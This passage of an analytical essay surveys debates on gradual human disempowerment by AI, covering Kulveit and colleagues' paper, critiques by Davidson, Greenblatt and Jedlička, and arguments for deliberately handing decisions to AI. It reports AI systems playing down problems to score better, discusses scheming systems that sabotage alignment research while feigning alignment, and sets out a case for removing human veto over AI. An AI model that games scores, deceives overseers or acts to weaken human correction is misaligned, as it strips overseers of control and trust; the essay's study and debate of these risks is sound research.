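Kulveit and his co-authors list four incentives to replace people with AI, of which competition is the most familiar. Once machines do a job better, using a human looks irresponsible as well as expensive. Duvenaud compares a hospital that still used human surgeons to one that let a visiting child operate. AI is also easier to scale. A company that needs ten thousand more accountants can copy software in an afternoon, whereas people take years to train. Gaps in regulation are another incentive, because employers have to follow rules on wages, hours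 and safety that don't apply to software.

The remaining incentive is to invest less in human skill, which could begin before machines are better than people. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and investors have less reason to pay for universities. Fewer people then become good at the work, so the expectation helps AI surpass them sooner.

Economists have a standard reply to fears of mass unemployment. Even if machines are better at everything, humans can do the work in which their disadvantage is smallest, and someone will pay them some wage for it. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that the trouble of involving a human can outweigh the value of their work. Most employers wouldn't want to hire a twelve-year-old, even for a dollar an hour and even if the law allowed it. This is a fair point, but it implies that humans become unemployable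 only when machines are far ahead of them.

The resulting loss of power could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure even basic needs. Duvenaud expects something like the relative kind to come first and thinks it could be pleasant for a long time, with cheap goods, excellent services and luxury apartments. The danger would come once the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy grew scarce. By then, an acre that supports a few families might instead run millions of digital minds, and keeping it for humans could start to look selfish.

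His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why anyone would bother to squeeze humans off the Earth when the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. Duvenaud replied that someone would have to be able to promise, on everyone's behalf, to leave humans alone. A monkey in a forest beside a growing city may be safe if a single government decides to protect the forest. But if the city grows plot by plot, someone will eventually live next to the last trees and want that land. Duvenaud admitted that he had no conclusive argument that humans would eventually lose even a small income. Owning shares and land might protect some of them for a long time. The case that humans will be disempowered absolutely is therefore weaker than the case that they will be disempowered relatively, though a longtermist may consider relative disempowerment bad enough.

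### Culture

Kulveit was mainly responsible for the argument about culture, which is the most original part of the paper and the hardest to test. It treats ideas and customs as things that spread, change and compete, with nothing to ensure that the ones that spread best are good for people. In the past, groups with very harmful customs tended to do badly. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex, and no longer exists.

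That check is already weaker now that the world is rich and has something close to a single global culture. AI could weaken it further. People will spend much of their time talking to machines, so whoever controls how a popular chatbot frames a controversial subject will strongly influence what everyone takes to be the normal view. And as AI systems begin to write for each other, ideas could spread and develop among them with very little human involvement, including ideas hostile to humans.

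Online video already shows how a market can produce something that neither side much likes. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know it is poor, but those who make something better lose their audience. Giving every producer an obedient AI assistant wouldn't fix this, because each assistant would help its owner compete for the same viewers. The example doesn't show that culture as a whole would turn against people, which is a larger and still speculative claim.

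### The state

Once a state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, it has less reason to care what its citizens think, even though they would need it more than ever. Duvenaud imagines a country where most people have no job and live on a basic income from the government. Political campaigning is then the only way for a group to get richer, so many people become more or less full-time activists. The government comes to see them as a source of instability rather than wealth. Governments that find ways to ignore their citizens would be more stable, and possibly more powerful, than governments that listen.

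Elections could continue throughout the handover. Politicians would rely on AI advisers, as good politicians already rely on human ones, and for some time voters might feel better represented than before. Some candidates would promise to protect jobs from AI. Duvenaud expects that, once in office, they would find no workable way to slow automation, and that frustrated voters would elect somebody else who made the same promise.

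The three systems may fail to correct problems in one another. A state could pass laws to protect human jobs, or public opinion could turn against companies that dismiss all their workers. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, companies can spend some of their profits from AI on lobbying and persuasion, and the friendlier laws and opinions that result will make them richer still. A state with powerful AI could also shape what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

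### One insurer and its regulator

Imagine a company that insures homes and a public agency that supervises it. All the AI systems involved do what their owners tell them.

An insurer might begin by letting an AI system read claims and suggest payments, which staff then approve. Customers get their money in two days instead of three weeks. After a year, managers find from the records that staff change about one suggestion in two hundred, usually for the worse. A rival has already stopped checking and cut its prices by a tenth, so the insurer stops checking too. Continuing to check would have meant more mistakes and fewer customers. But the company no longer has staff who see every claim and might notice a pattern of unfair refusals.

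It also stops hiring trainees, since it can't honestly offer them a career. This saves money and is probably fairer to the trainees. Fifteen years later, the last employees who can judge a difficult claim without the software retire.

The agency has forty inspectors to supervise several million automated decisions each year. Reading a small sample by hand would catch very little, so the agency buys an AI auditor to track how fast the insurer pays, how many customers complain and how much money the insurer keeps in reserve. This decision is also sensible. The insurer's managers then tell their own system to do well on those measures. The system learns to predict which customers will complain and settles generously with them. Complaints fall, but people who seldom complain, perhaps because they are old or don't speak the language well, get less than they should.

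Then a neighbouring country abolishes its rule that a named person must answer for every refused claim, and two large insurers move there. The finance ministry used to collect income tax from thousands of claims handlers but now taxes the insurers' profits instead, so it asks the agency to abolish the rule too. The agency agrees because the rule would protect nobody if every insurer moved abroad.

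A customer whose claim was wrongly refused can still write to the company, the agency or a member of parliament, and an AI system at each will send a polite, well-written answer. Every choice that led here was reasonable for the people who made it, and several made customers better off at the time. Together, these choices removed the staff who could see a problem, the officials who could check for it and much of the ministry's reason to care. Undoing one wouldn't help much. If the insurer brought back human reviewers, it would lose business to its rivals and struggle to find anyone who still knew how to do the job.

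A weak point in the story is that the agency could tell its auditor to read every file and look for unfair refusals, which forty inspectors could not have done. Obedient AI would help people notice trouble as well as cause it, and Tom Davidson's reply to the paper starts from a similar idea.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat society as a passive recipient of technology. He writes that their scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, above all conflict, backlash and organised resistance.

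Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of resistance to automation. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and strikes by screenwriters who demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička can imagine politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people AI has displaced.

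He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter laws and stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Disempowerment that is "global and permanent", in the paper's words, would have to happen despite all these differences. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could also help prevent it, because if enough people expect AI to transform society, they may act early enough to change its course. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

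Jedlička's complaint about feedback goes too far. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues describe at some length the feedback that now protects people, and argue that it will weaken. Duvenaud says that AI would make people better at seeing what is happening and at coordinating, and that it isn't clear whether this would outweigh the harmful pressure. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that the scenarios include very little about open conflict, which would surely be part of any change this large.

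Resistance may also fail, since people often see a disaster coming and do not prevent it. Duvenaud mentions the First World War, when efforts to avoid the war arguably made it more likely, and the way companies grow more bureaucratic although everyone knows that it happens. Governments might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and give the public restricted versions, because few governments would tolerate a system that was really good at organising protests against them. In the AXRP (2021) interview, Christiano said that once AI systems do almost all the work, nearly everyone who does anything in the world would oppose going back, if the systems count as "people".

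Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a government which crushes a revolt can come out stronger. He gives no estimate of how likely backlash is to succeed. His examples aren't very encouraging either, since he says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

The timing of resistance probably matters more than its strength. Screenwriters can strike because studios need scripts. A general strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve nothing, and a riot is far less threatening to a government with automated police. So Jedlička's objection is most convincing for the next stage of automation, while employers and armies still depend on people. Serious conflict that comes early could well lead to lasting protections. His point about differences between countries also depends on how much a cautious country would lose. A country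 could keep its restrictions for decades if they made it only slightly poorer, but not if they left it unable to defend itself.

Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose touch with the state little by little until much of the military is automated, and then lose power quickly, perhaps in a coup. He describes the problem as a race, because humans have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and AI is likely to improve coordination while reducing human influence. If coordination improves too late, machines may coordinate without people. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, where "doom" means any destruction of much of what humanity values, including by takeover. That estimate seems high for a process that gives people so many chances to intervene, especially from someone who says it isn't clear which of these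 two effects would win.

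## Whether obedient AI would prevent gradual disempowerment

As the insurer automated, its customers became worse off and the officials who supervised it lost control of it, but its shareholders kept collecting the profits. The shareholders could also have asked their AI system at any point whether they were about to lose control of the company, and an obedient system would presumably have told them. So it is hard to see how obedient AI could leave every human without power, and several researchers who worry a great deal about AI doubt that it would.

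Tom Davidson, who also studies how small groups might use AI to stage coups, set out these doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He called his notes very rough and had spent only a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, who nevertheless wrote long replies. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding nearly all the power.

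### Leaders with truthful advisers

Davidson agrees that states will have less reason to look after their citizens once nobody needs their labour, but he disagrees about what happens to the people at the top. Without wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human unless somebody gives AI systems property of their own. Whether the owners could hold on to it is a question for economics. People with money would also keep some influence over culture, because although AI might make nearly all the films and news, humans would decide which to pay for. Those who fell for addictive or manipulative products would visibly do badly, and Davidson expects others to copy the people who were flourishing.

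Davidson then asks how the leaders of the United States and China, and the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them. If developers had solved alignment, each could have a truthful, superintelligent assistant to warn them that their present course would end in disaster, and they would have strong selfish reasons to change it. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and their assistants could help them reach an agreement. Even if economic and military competition became ferocious, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI delegates had won.

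Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He did not calculate this number, so it mostly shows that he thinks the difference is large.

### Whether selfishness is enough

Davidson's argument may require leaders to cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had already made an argument that doesn't require this in an online discussion of the original paper. His argument assumes single-single alignment, where one AI system reliably serves one person.

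A leader with such a system would ask it what would happen under each way of running the organisation, and would reject any arrangement that reduced the leader's power. This would work even if leaders weren't wise or public-spirited. Greenblatt thinks few of them would put an AI in charge of a company and tell it to serve the company's mission over the people who control the company, because this would obviously weaken them. Shareholders would vote against it for the same reason. If some organisations slipped out of human control anyway, everyone else could sue them. Even if those organisations kept their resources, they would probably have only part of the world's total.

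Greenblatt conceded that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI as well as they could to something like a charity's mission. He also thought it plausible that some people would grab power by deceiving everyone else about what the AI systems were doing. But he did not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations had deluded them.

Another participant expected competition to defeat this kind of caution, and illustrated this with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B give the same order, but add that the humans must stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

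Greenblatt changed the model to one with two AI companies, A and B, at the start of very rapid progress. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's, while using a tiny share of the resources to keep B's humans alive and letting them decide later how to use the rest, so B's chance of winning stays close to one half.

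If alignment is not solved, B has to stop for a month of safety work. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which is true in a third of cases. Greenblatt gave the safety work an even chance of success, so B's chance falls from one half to one sixth. But this drop comes from the difficulty of aligning AI, so it doesn't show that obedient AI would disempower anyone.

Greenblatt expected B to face this disadvantage once. His opponent expected it to recur, because careful people would want to check every new system before trusting it, while careless people would release it without checking. If B's chance fell by two-thirds in each of three rounds, it would end up at about 2 per cent.

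### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit replied to both critics. Under Davidson's post, he objected to Davidson's use of "aligned". Kulveit meant the word in roughly its ordinary sense, that a system does what its developer wants, and added that it resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI were aligned in this sense, and that they don't have to end with a few humans in charge. If "aligned" instead means that a system does what humanity would want after long and careful thought, alignment would prevent the problem, but only because the definition already includes the solution.

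Davidson accepted the weaker definition and still disagreed, so the dispute is about more than definitions. If AI systems resolved conflicts between people's wishes about as well as a fairly competent human, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Kulveit's more important reply is that organisations develop and deploy most AI, and he expects them to align it with their own interests. He also thinks organisations are much less loyal to humans than they look. A chief executive or prime minister pursues some personal aims and tries not to do egregious harm to shareholders or citizens, but also does what the company needs to grow or the state needs to stay strong. Kulveit told Greenblatt that such leaders get a share of the power, status and money, and in exchange each one "serves the local god". Leaders don't notice most of this bargaining. If Kulveit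 is right, leaders have less power to protect than Greenblatt supposes, and may not want to use it as he expects.

If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, Kulveit expects humans to end up approving decisions without any real power over them. The systems might instead serve particular people, such as the American president, but that would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which he thinks both the American state and its citizens would fight.

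Kulveit also doubted that asking AI for advice would solve the problem. He imagined an AI politely telling its user that the country is on course for gradual disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching, and offers mental health advice instead.

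Davidson asked what would make a government's AI serve the state so faithfully that it disempowered the officials in charge, and why they wouldn't see this coming and change its goals. He added that protecting the people is one of the state's formal goals. Kulveit's dilemma also leaves out an arrangement that many countries already use for human officials. A ministry's AI could take orders from a minister but be bound by parliament's budget and court rulings. Humans would then control it jointly, with no one person in charge.

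Shared control makes large changes harder, because many people have to agree on them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that when a system answers to many people with conflicting aims, alignment becomes "a question of institutional design and power". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how joint control might weaken through repeated delegation, leaving people with their votes and formal authority but little else.

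Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal authority without power. Kings once had a large say in which customs duties to collect and could spend the proceeds, whereas His Majesty's Revenue and Customs now collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say. A commenter objected that kings did not lose this power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. This is a good objection, although it also shows that a ruler can see a threat clearly and still lose. However, those kings lost to other people. Obedient AI would not rebel by itself, so a revolt against its owners would still transfer power from some humans to others.

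### When leaders ignore good advice

One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers now. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes calls this pattern the conservation of wisdom. If people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't give it to them. A politician who dislikes hearing about distant risks can tell an obedient system to stop mentioning them.

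Greenblatt's argument can hold even if some leaders don't listen to their AIs, because those who do will keep their own power. That reasoning works for private wealth but much less well for treaties. Byrnes imagines that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate an end to a race to weaken oversight of AI, while the other half think the idea is stupid. The race continues, and the first half have to compete in it.

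A leader could also understand the warning and go ahead anyway. Another co-author described a deal in which someone is rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, since anyone who loses power in the short run won't have any later. Davidson asked why the person would not hand over to an AI that represents their interests instead. The co-author replied that there would be trade-offs, and his real objection was that safe systems would probably perform much worse than risky ones.

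Davidson conceded that AI advisers seem less likely to give enough warning of a future that falls far short of its potential than of one in which everyone dies. This is a large concession for a longtermist. Leaders have an obvious selfish reason to avoid death or poverty, but many may not care much about what happens to the rest of the universe.

### Whether partial alignment would last

Alignment also comes in degrees. AI systems might not want to take over the world but still fail to serve people fully, for instance by doing whatever earns a good score. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in this middle case, because badly misaligned AI would lead to an ordinary takeover and well-aligned AI would leave at least some humans in charge. He doubts it would be a stable state.

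He argues that the middle condition would disappear, because gradual disempowerment takes years and people would spend those years trying to fix the problem. They could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would do the research better. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work and pretending to be aligned, as systems that seek power would do.

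Davidson also considers the possibility that the systems might do poor alignment research simply because it earns the same reward as good research. He thinks people would probably notice, since the systems would have no reason to hide this once they had received the reward. Attempts to repair the systems might then succeed, or might accidentally produce systems that seek power. But he allows that the systems could remain neither repaired nor power-seeking.

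It seems more likely to persist than he suggests. The AI systems that Redwood described already play down problems with their work to get a better score, apparently without any wider plan. Alignment research is also hard to grade, because a wrong paper can convince people for years. Participants in the discussion with Greenblatt added that companies might build AI that is excellent at profitable work but weak at alignment research, and that some faults might take a long time to appear. One of them pointed out that gradual progress can still be very fast. The feedback loop therefore depends mainly on whether people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good.

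*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare, and no competitors, could still find it rational to weaken people's ability to overrule it, because a welfare goal gives so little weight to preserving that ability. However, an AI that does this is no longer obedient, so the argument doesn't refute Davidson. It is still a good reason to be careful about what developers align AI with.

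### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tried to make the opposing case as strong as he could. He imagined about 20 companies at the frontier of AI, spread across the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, with hundreds of others adapting their systems for particular customers. The systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. They return a tiny share of the value to their owners and direct more than 99 per cent to their own goals.

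People then adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. Some decide that an AI that wants to make paperclips has as much right to resources as anyone, or that AI systems are humanity's proper successors. Others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. More cautious people start fewer AI companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy.

The leaders might fail to stop gradual disempowerment because there are hundreds of them, many have old grudges, and it wouldn't kill them. Treaties are also hard to verify. One country's AI can't trust another country's AI to keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, but the other country won't admit an inspector that it hasn't been able to inspect.

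Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. He expects fewer people to hold power, which would make coordination easier. He also notes that culture often changes because an older generation dies, and this might no longer happen. A co-author answered that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

The 20-company story includes misaligned AI, so it does not contradict Davidson's main claim. His other attempt assumes that alignment is solved. Companies know how to make AI truthful, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Truthful systems also keep saying awkward things about the companies' own products, so the companies stop offering them. They don't admit this even internally, so their managers and owners have no truthful adviser either. Governments similarly choose systems that justify their competitive policies, and the world's leaders never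 receive the warning they were supposed to get.

A minority would still want the truth. They could invest well and keep their share of the world's wealth, but Davidson supposes that this share would be below 1 per cent. They would lose a vote on how to use the resources of space.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't consider it a large threat. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful system for themselves. These replies are decent when the danger is a collapsing bridge or an approaching war, but weaker for a loss of influence that takes 50 years, since no customer can check such a forecast in time. The scenario also supports Kulveit's complaint about definitions, because a system that flatters a user who wants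 flattery is doing what the user wants.

### Power in a few hands

Even if Davidson and Greenblatt are right, a small group of humans could gain control over everyone else, leaving most people with almost no influence. This power concentration could happen through a coup. Davidson also describes a slower route, in which owners and officials let markets, politics and culture take their course. This disempowers everyone else, even if nobody in the elite breaks the law or sets out to seize power.

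*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explains why the elite might let this happen. They argue that if AI can do people's work, states and companies "no longer have an incentive to care about regular people". The name comes from the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil or minerals neglect their citizens. In an early version of the argument, Drago wrote that AI able to do most human work would be more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because only immensely wealthy groups can develop it and a few of them will control it. He expected the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available. But on the Limitless Podcast he said the curse is a set of incentives, so the powerful are not guaranteed to stop caring.

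The intelligence curse argument closely resembles Kulveit's claim that states serve people because states need them. It is easier to defend, because Drago and Laine need only explain why powerful people would neglect everyone else, while Kulveit also has to explain how the powerful lose control.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of humans living alongside more capable AI. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party in the model, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Institutions that protect the weak by making conflict damaging may fail if the damage becomes small compared with what AI can produce. Laws would help if they still constrained the strong after ordinary people had lost all leverage, but the outcome would then depend on whoever enforced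 them.

Power concentration might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. A small ruling group might quarrel, or its heirs might restore elections. But rulers with an obedient robot army would have much less to fear from a revolt than any past dictator. Even a modest chance that their rule lasts gives longtermists reason to worry.

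The ruling group might not be secure either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states which don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, even if their AI is aligned. One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt feared that a country which supported its whole population would lose to one that spent everything on power. Earlier, when someone doubted that keeping humans alive would be cheap, Greenblatt had estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output and would cost a smaller share of a much richer world. That seems right about survival, but we can infer little from it about whether the rulers would give people a comfortable life or a vote.

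### What each side has to assume

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* found it hard to tell whether Kulveit and his co-authors think most people would never get an AI that really represents them, or think people would lose power even if everyone had one. Kulveit's replies depend more on the first view, and the hundred-year deal depends on the second.

Davidson's and Greenblatt's arguments both require at least some powerful people to have AI advisers that tell them the truth about the near and distant future. Those people must ask for advice, listen to it, and be able to redirect the organisations they head. Keeping AI aligned must also take few resources, or take them only once, because otherwise careless rivals will replace careful leaders. Greenblatt's argument doesn't require leaders to cooperate unless they face a threat that none can escape alone.

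Competition alone is not enough to support Kulveit's side. If every AI obeys a person, competition mostly moves power from cautious people to ruthless ones, so humans still hold it. For all humans to lose power, the people at the top must be unable to change what their organisations' AI systems do, or must not want to. They might not want to because flattering systems have misled them, because they have accepted a comfortable deal, or because they think AI deserves to inherit the world. Alternatively, safe AI might always be at a disadvantage. Any of these could happen to some leaders, and probably will. But it would have to happen to nearly all the leaders with enough power to matter, in every major country. If AI is obedient, power concentration therefore looks considerably more likely than the loss of all human power.

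## Whether handing power to AI on purpose could be right

Some longtermists think humans could do more harm by keeping power than by handing it to AI. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might not give leaders enough warning of a future that falls far short of its potential. Supporters of a deliberate handover expect people to ignore such a warning even when they hear it, so they would rather let suitable AI systems decide.

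### The moral case

The fullest version of this argument is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. It starts from the claim that AI could make better decisions than people. Evolution shaped human motives without regard for morality, whereas developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest. AI systems could also be much more intelligent than people, and quick enough to deal with threats that develop faster than any human can make decisions.

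The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. This is weak evidence for handing power to AI, because companies train their systems to be pleasant in conversation, and the systems Redwood described still cheat to get better scores. But the argument is mainly about future systems, and Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment before any large handover.

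The second part concerns which AI systems should get the power. Bentham's Bulldog wants "morally reflective" ones, which think hard about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. An AI that faithfully served present-day moral beliefs might preserve them forever, and almost any past society that preserved its own beliefs this way would have kept terrible things, such as torture and systematic discrimination. It would be suspicious if ours were the first society without serious moral errors. One possible error is neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. Another is mistreating digital minds (conscious software), which might eventually far outnumber humans.

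Good advice might not be enough to correct these errors. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, rarely do much about it. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to respond the same way if an AI tells them to take digital minds seriously.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures to show how much is at stake. In the optimal future, AI systems find the right values and pursue them. In the compromise future, there are no objectively right values to find, so the systems strike a bargain among the moral views people would hold after careful reflection. In the unguided future, humans carry on much as they do now. The blogger guesses that the compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided future less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

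The guesses are extreme because some moral questions affect everything else. For example, on one view in population ethics, the value of a universe is its total wellbeing, so a universe with vast numbers of barely happy people could be ideal. On another view, a new life is good only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, so the same universe could be worse than an empty one.

Taken literally, these numbers would favour a handover even if it were very likely to fail. Suppose the optimal future is worth 100, so the unguided future is worth less than 1. A handover with a 2 per cent chance of the optimal future and a 98 per cent chance of nothing valuable would have an expected value of 2, so it would beat human control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble. The calculation also compares handover with permanent human control, but people could keep power for another 50 years and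 then hand it over. The argument is therefore a much stronger case against permanently ruling out a handover than for making one soon.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a bargain in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people would be giving up distant galaxies they care little about. This closely resembles the case that Bales was unsure whether to call disempowerment, except that here people would choose it. For a longtermist, the bargain hands over nearly everything of value, so it is very attractive if the AI systems have good values and disastrous if they don't.

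### What the AI systems would have to be good at

Before a handover, Bentham's Bulldog would look for AI systems that have no hidden plans, hold stable preferences but revise them for good reasons, and have already made good decisions with less at stake, such as running a company. The systems would also have to be better than the best humans at philosophy. Professional philosophers could judge this, or researchers could build a test. However, philosophers still disagree about population ethics, so there are no agreed answers to the questions that matter most. Philosophers could check whether an argument was careful and original, but a careful argument can still reach the wrong conclusion.

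Greenblatt raised a similar problem in reply to *Types of Handoff to AIs*. He listed three conditions for a full decision-handoff to be likely to go well:

1. The AI systems are wise and competent even at open-ended work that is extremely hard to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy.
2. They actually try to do what people want on this work.
3. They don't seek power for their own ends, or do so only slightly.

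Most discussion of takeover is about the third condition. Greenblatt thinks the first two might be larger obstacles in practice.

Safety strategies, like alignment research, are hard to grade. Developers may not find out for years whether a strategy was good, and they will never see what the alternatives would have done. If they reward the strategies that look best, they may get a system whose strategies are merely persuasive. Even if it isn't plotting anything, such a system might not know how to do better, which would fail the first condition, or it might know how but not try, which would fail the second.

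In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt expects that if researchers had cheap, safe tests that closely matched the real situation, they could probably solve scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers, without too much trouble. Making AI fit to take over hard-to-check work might still be difficult, though he expects commercial pressure to solve part of that problem because customers also want AI that is good at messy work. He still thinks that scheming accounts for a large part of the overall difficulty and that a scheming system could make the tests misleading.

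Greenblatt, like Davidson, hopes that the first systems may not have to be perfect, because good enough ones would build better successors. His rough target is judgement that matches top human experts'. Given a good start, he thinks the systems would have perhaps a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small lead over rivals, such as a month. But getting a good start is the hardest part, and he says a rushed handover would be hugely risky.

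Greenblatt also defends a much narrower handover than Bentham's Bulldog does. His AI systems would do nearly all the work of making later AI safe and handling other urgent dangers, but humans could still correct them. Humans would also keep the long-run decisions about values, including how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space, which are the decisions Bentham's Bulldog most wants to take away from them. So someone could support Greenblatt's handover in an emergency and reject the moral case entirely.

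### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo's group expects leaders to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. The same leaders could easily make both mistakes, though one seems reckless and the other timid.

Leaders can hand off trust to AI without deciding to. A company lets its AI systems do more of its research, then manage their own data centres, then design their successors. Each change speeds up the work and looks like a technical matter. Anyone who worries can take comfort that humans still make all the important decisions. Handing off decisions is more visible, and a politician who lets an AI settle the defence budget will have to defend that in public. Human approval of decisions can therefore make the early handoff of trust look safe, which gives leaders a strong reason to keep requiring that approval. Redwood Research describes a related bias, in which developers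 put off a handoff because it sounds frightening but go on building more powerful AI.

The result could be what Kokotajlo calls the worst of both worlds, in which AI systems would be able to seize power if they tried, while problems they could have solved waited for human approval. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart in 2028. The human committee in charge raises no objection, because its earlier objections only wasted time. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wise AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while people in government also use a veto to refuse results they don't want, however skilfully pursued.

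Under Greenblatt's conditions, leaders hand off trust too early if they can't yet be confident that the third condition holds, and they hand off decisions too late only if all three hold and they still delay. Until all three hold, some delay could be sensible, as Kokotajlo's group allows. The prediction about trust therefore seems more secure than the one about decisions, which depends on developers having solved the problems Greenblatt finds hardest.

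Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also differ in emphasis over emergencies. Greenblatt thinks it could plausibly be right to hand trust to AI systems even if there is a serious chance that they are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. Kokotajlo accepts this possibility, giving the example of an arms race that is about to become a world war, but he urges people not to treat handing trust to untrustworthy systems as reasonable just because it will probably happen. His caution seems wise, since a company that wants to move faster can nearly always describe its situation as an emergency.

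### Whether people could take decisions back

A handover would be much less dangerous if people could reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handover should include a legal way for humans to take back control, something like a constitutional convention. After trust-handoff, though, the law would work only if the AI systems chose to obey it.

AI systems that had been given power might choose to give it back. Well-meaning systems might do so if they concluded that people had handed it over by mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed or because they had exaggerated some outside danger. They might also do so after finishing a limited job, such as ending a race to build superintelligence or preventing coups, or if they couldn't go further without becoming more capable and couldn't be sure of staying trustworthy if they did. Even misaligned systems might hand decisions back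 if they were honest about their own faults, although people would be relying on the part of their character that happened to be sound.

If any of this is likely, people should keep their parliaments, courts and ministries during the handover. But an institution can still exist after its members have forgotten how to do its work. Officials might spend those years reviewing options that AI systems had prepared. That takes judgement, but it doesn't give them practice at finding options, choosing under pressure and carrying out decisions. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, so each new generation of officials would be worse prepared than the last. The insurer in the earlier example had the same problem once the last employees who could assess a difficult claim retired.

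A successful handover would make this worse. If the AI systems kept making good decisions, nobody would notice how much skill people had lost, and paying officials to practise would look like a waste of money. A country could still require officials to make some real decisions without AI, much as armies hold exercises in peacetime, but it would have to accept some worse decisions for decades. Nobody has worked out how much practice people would need to govern a world that AI systems had made far more complicated.

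Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control can be irreversible too. Humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods, and the blogger doesn't find it obvious that leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back. This is a fair warning that delay may not be safe, since a dictatorship or a war could close off the choice. Still, humans who keep power can hand it over whenever they like, whereas getting it back would depend on the systems returning it and on humans remembering how to use it.

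### Self-government and consent

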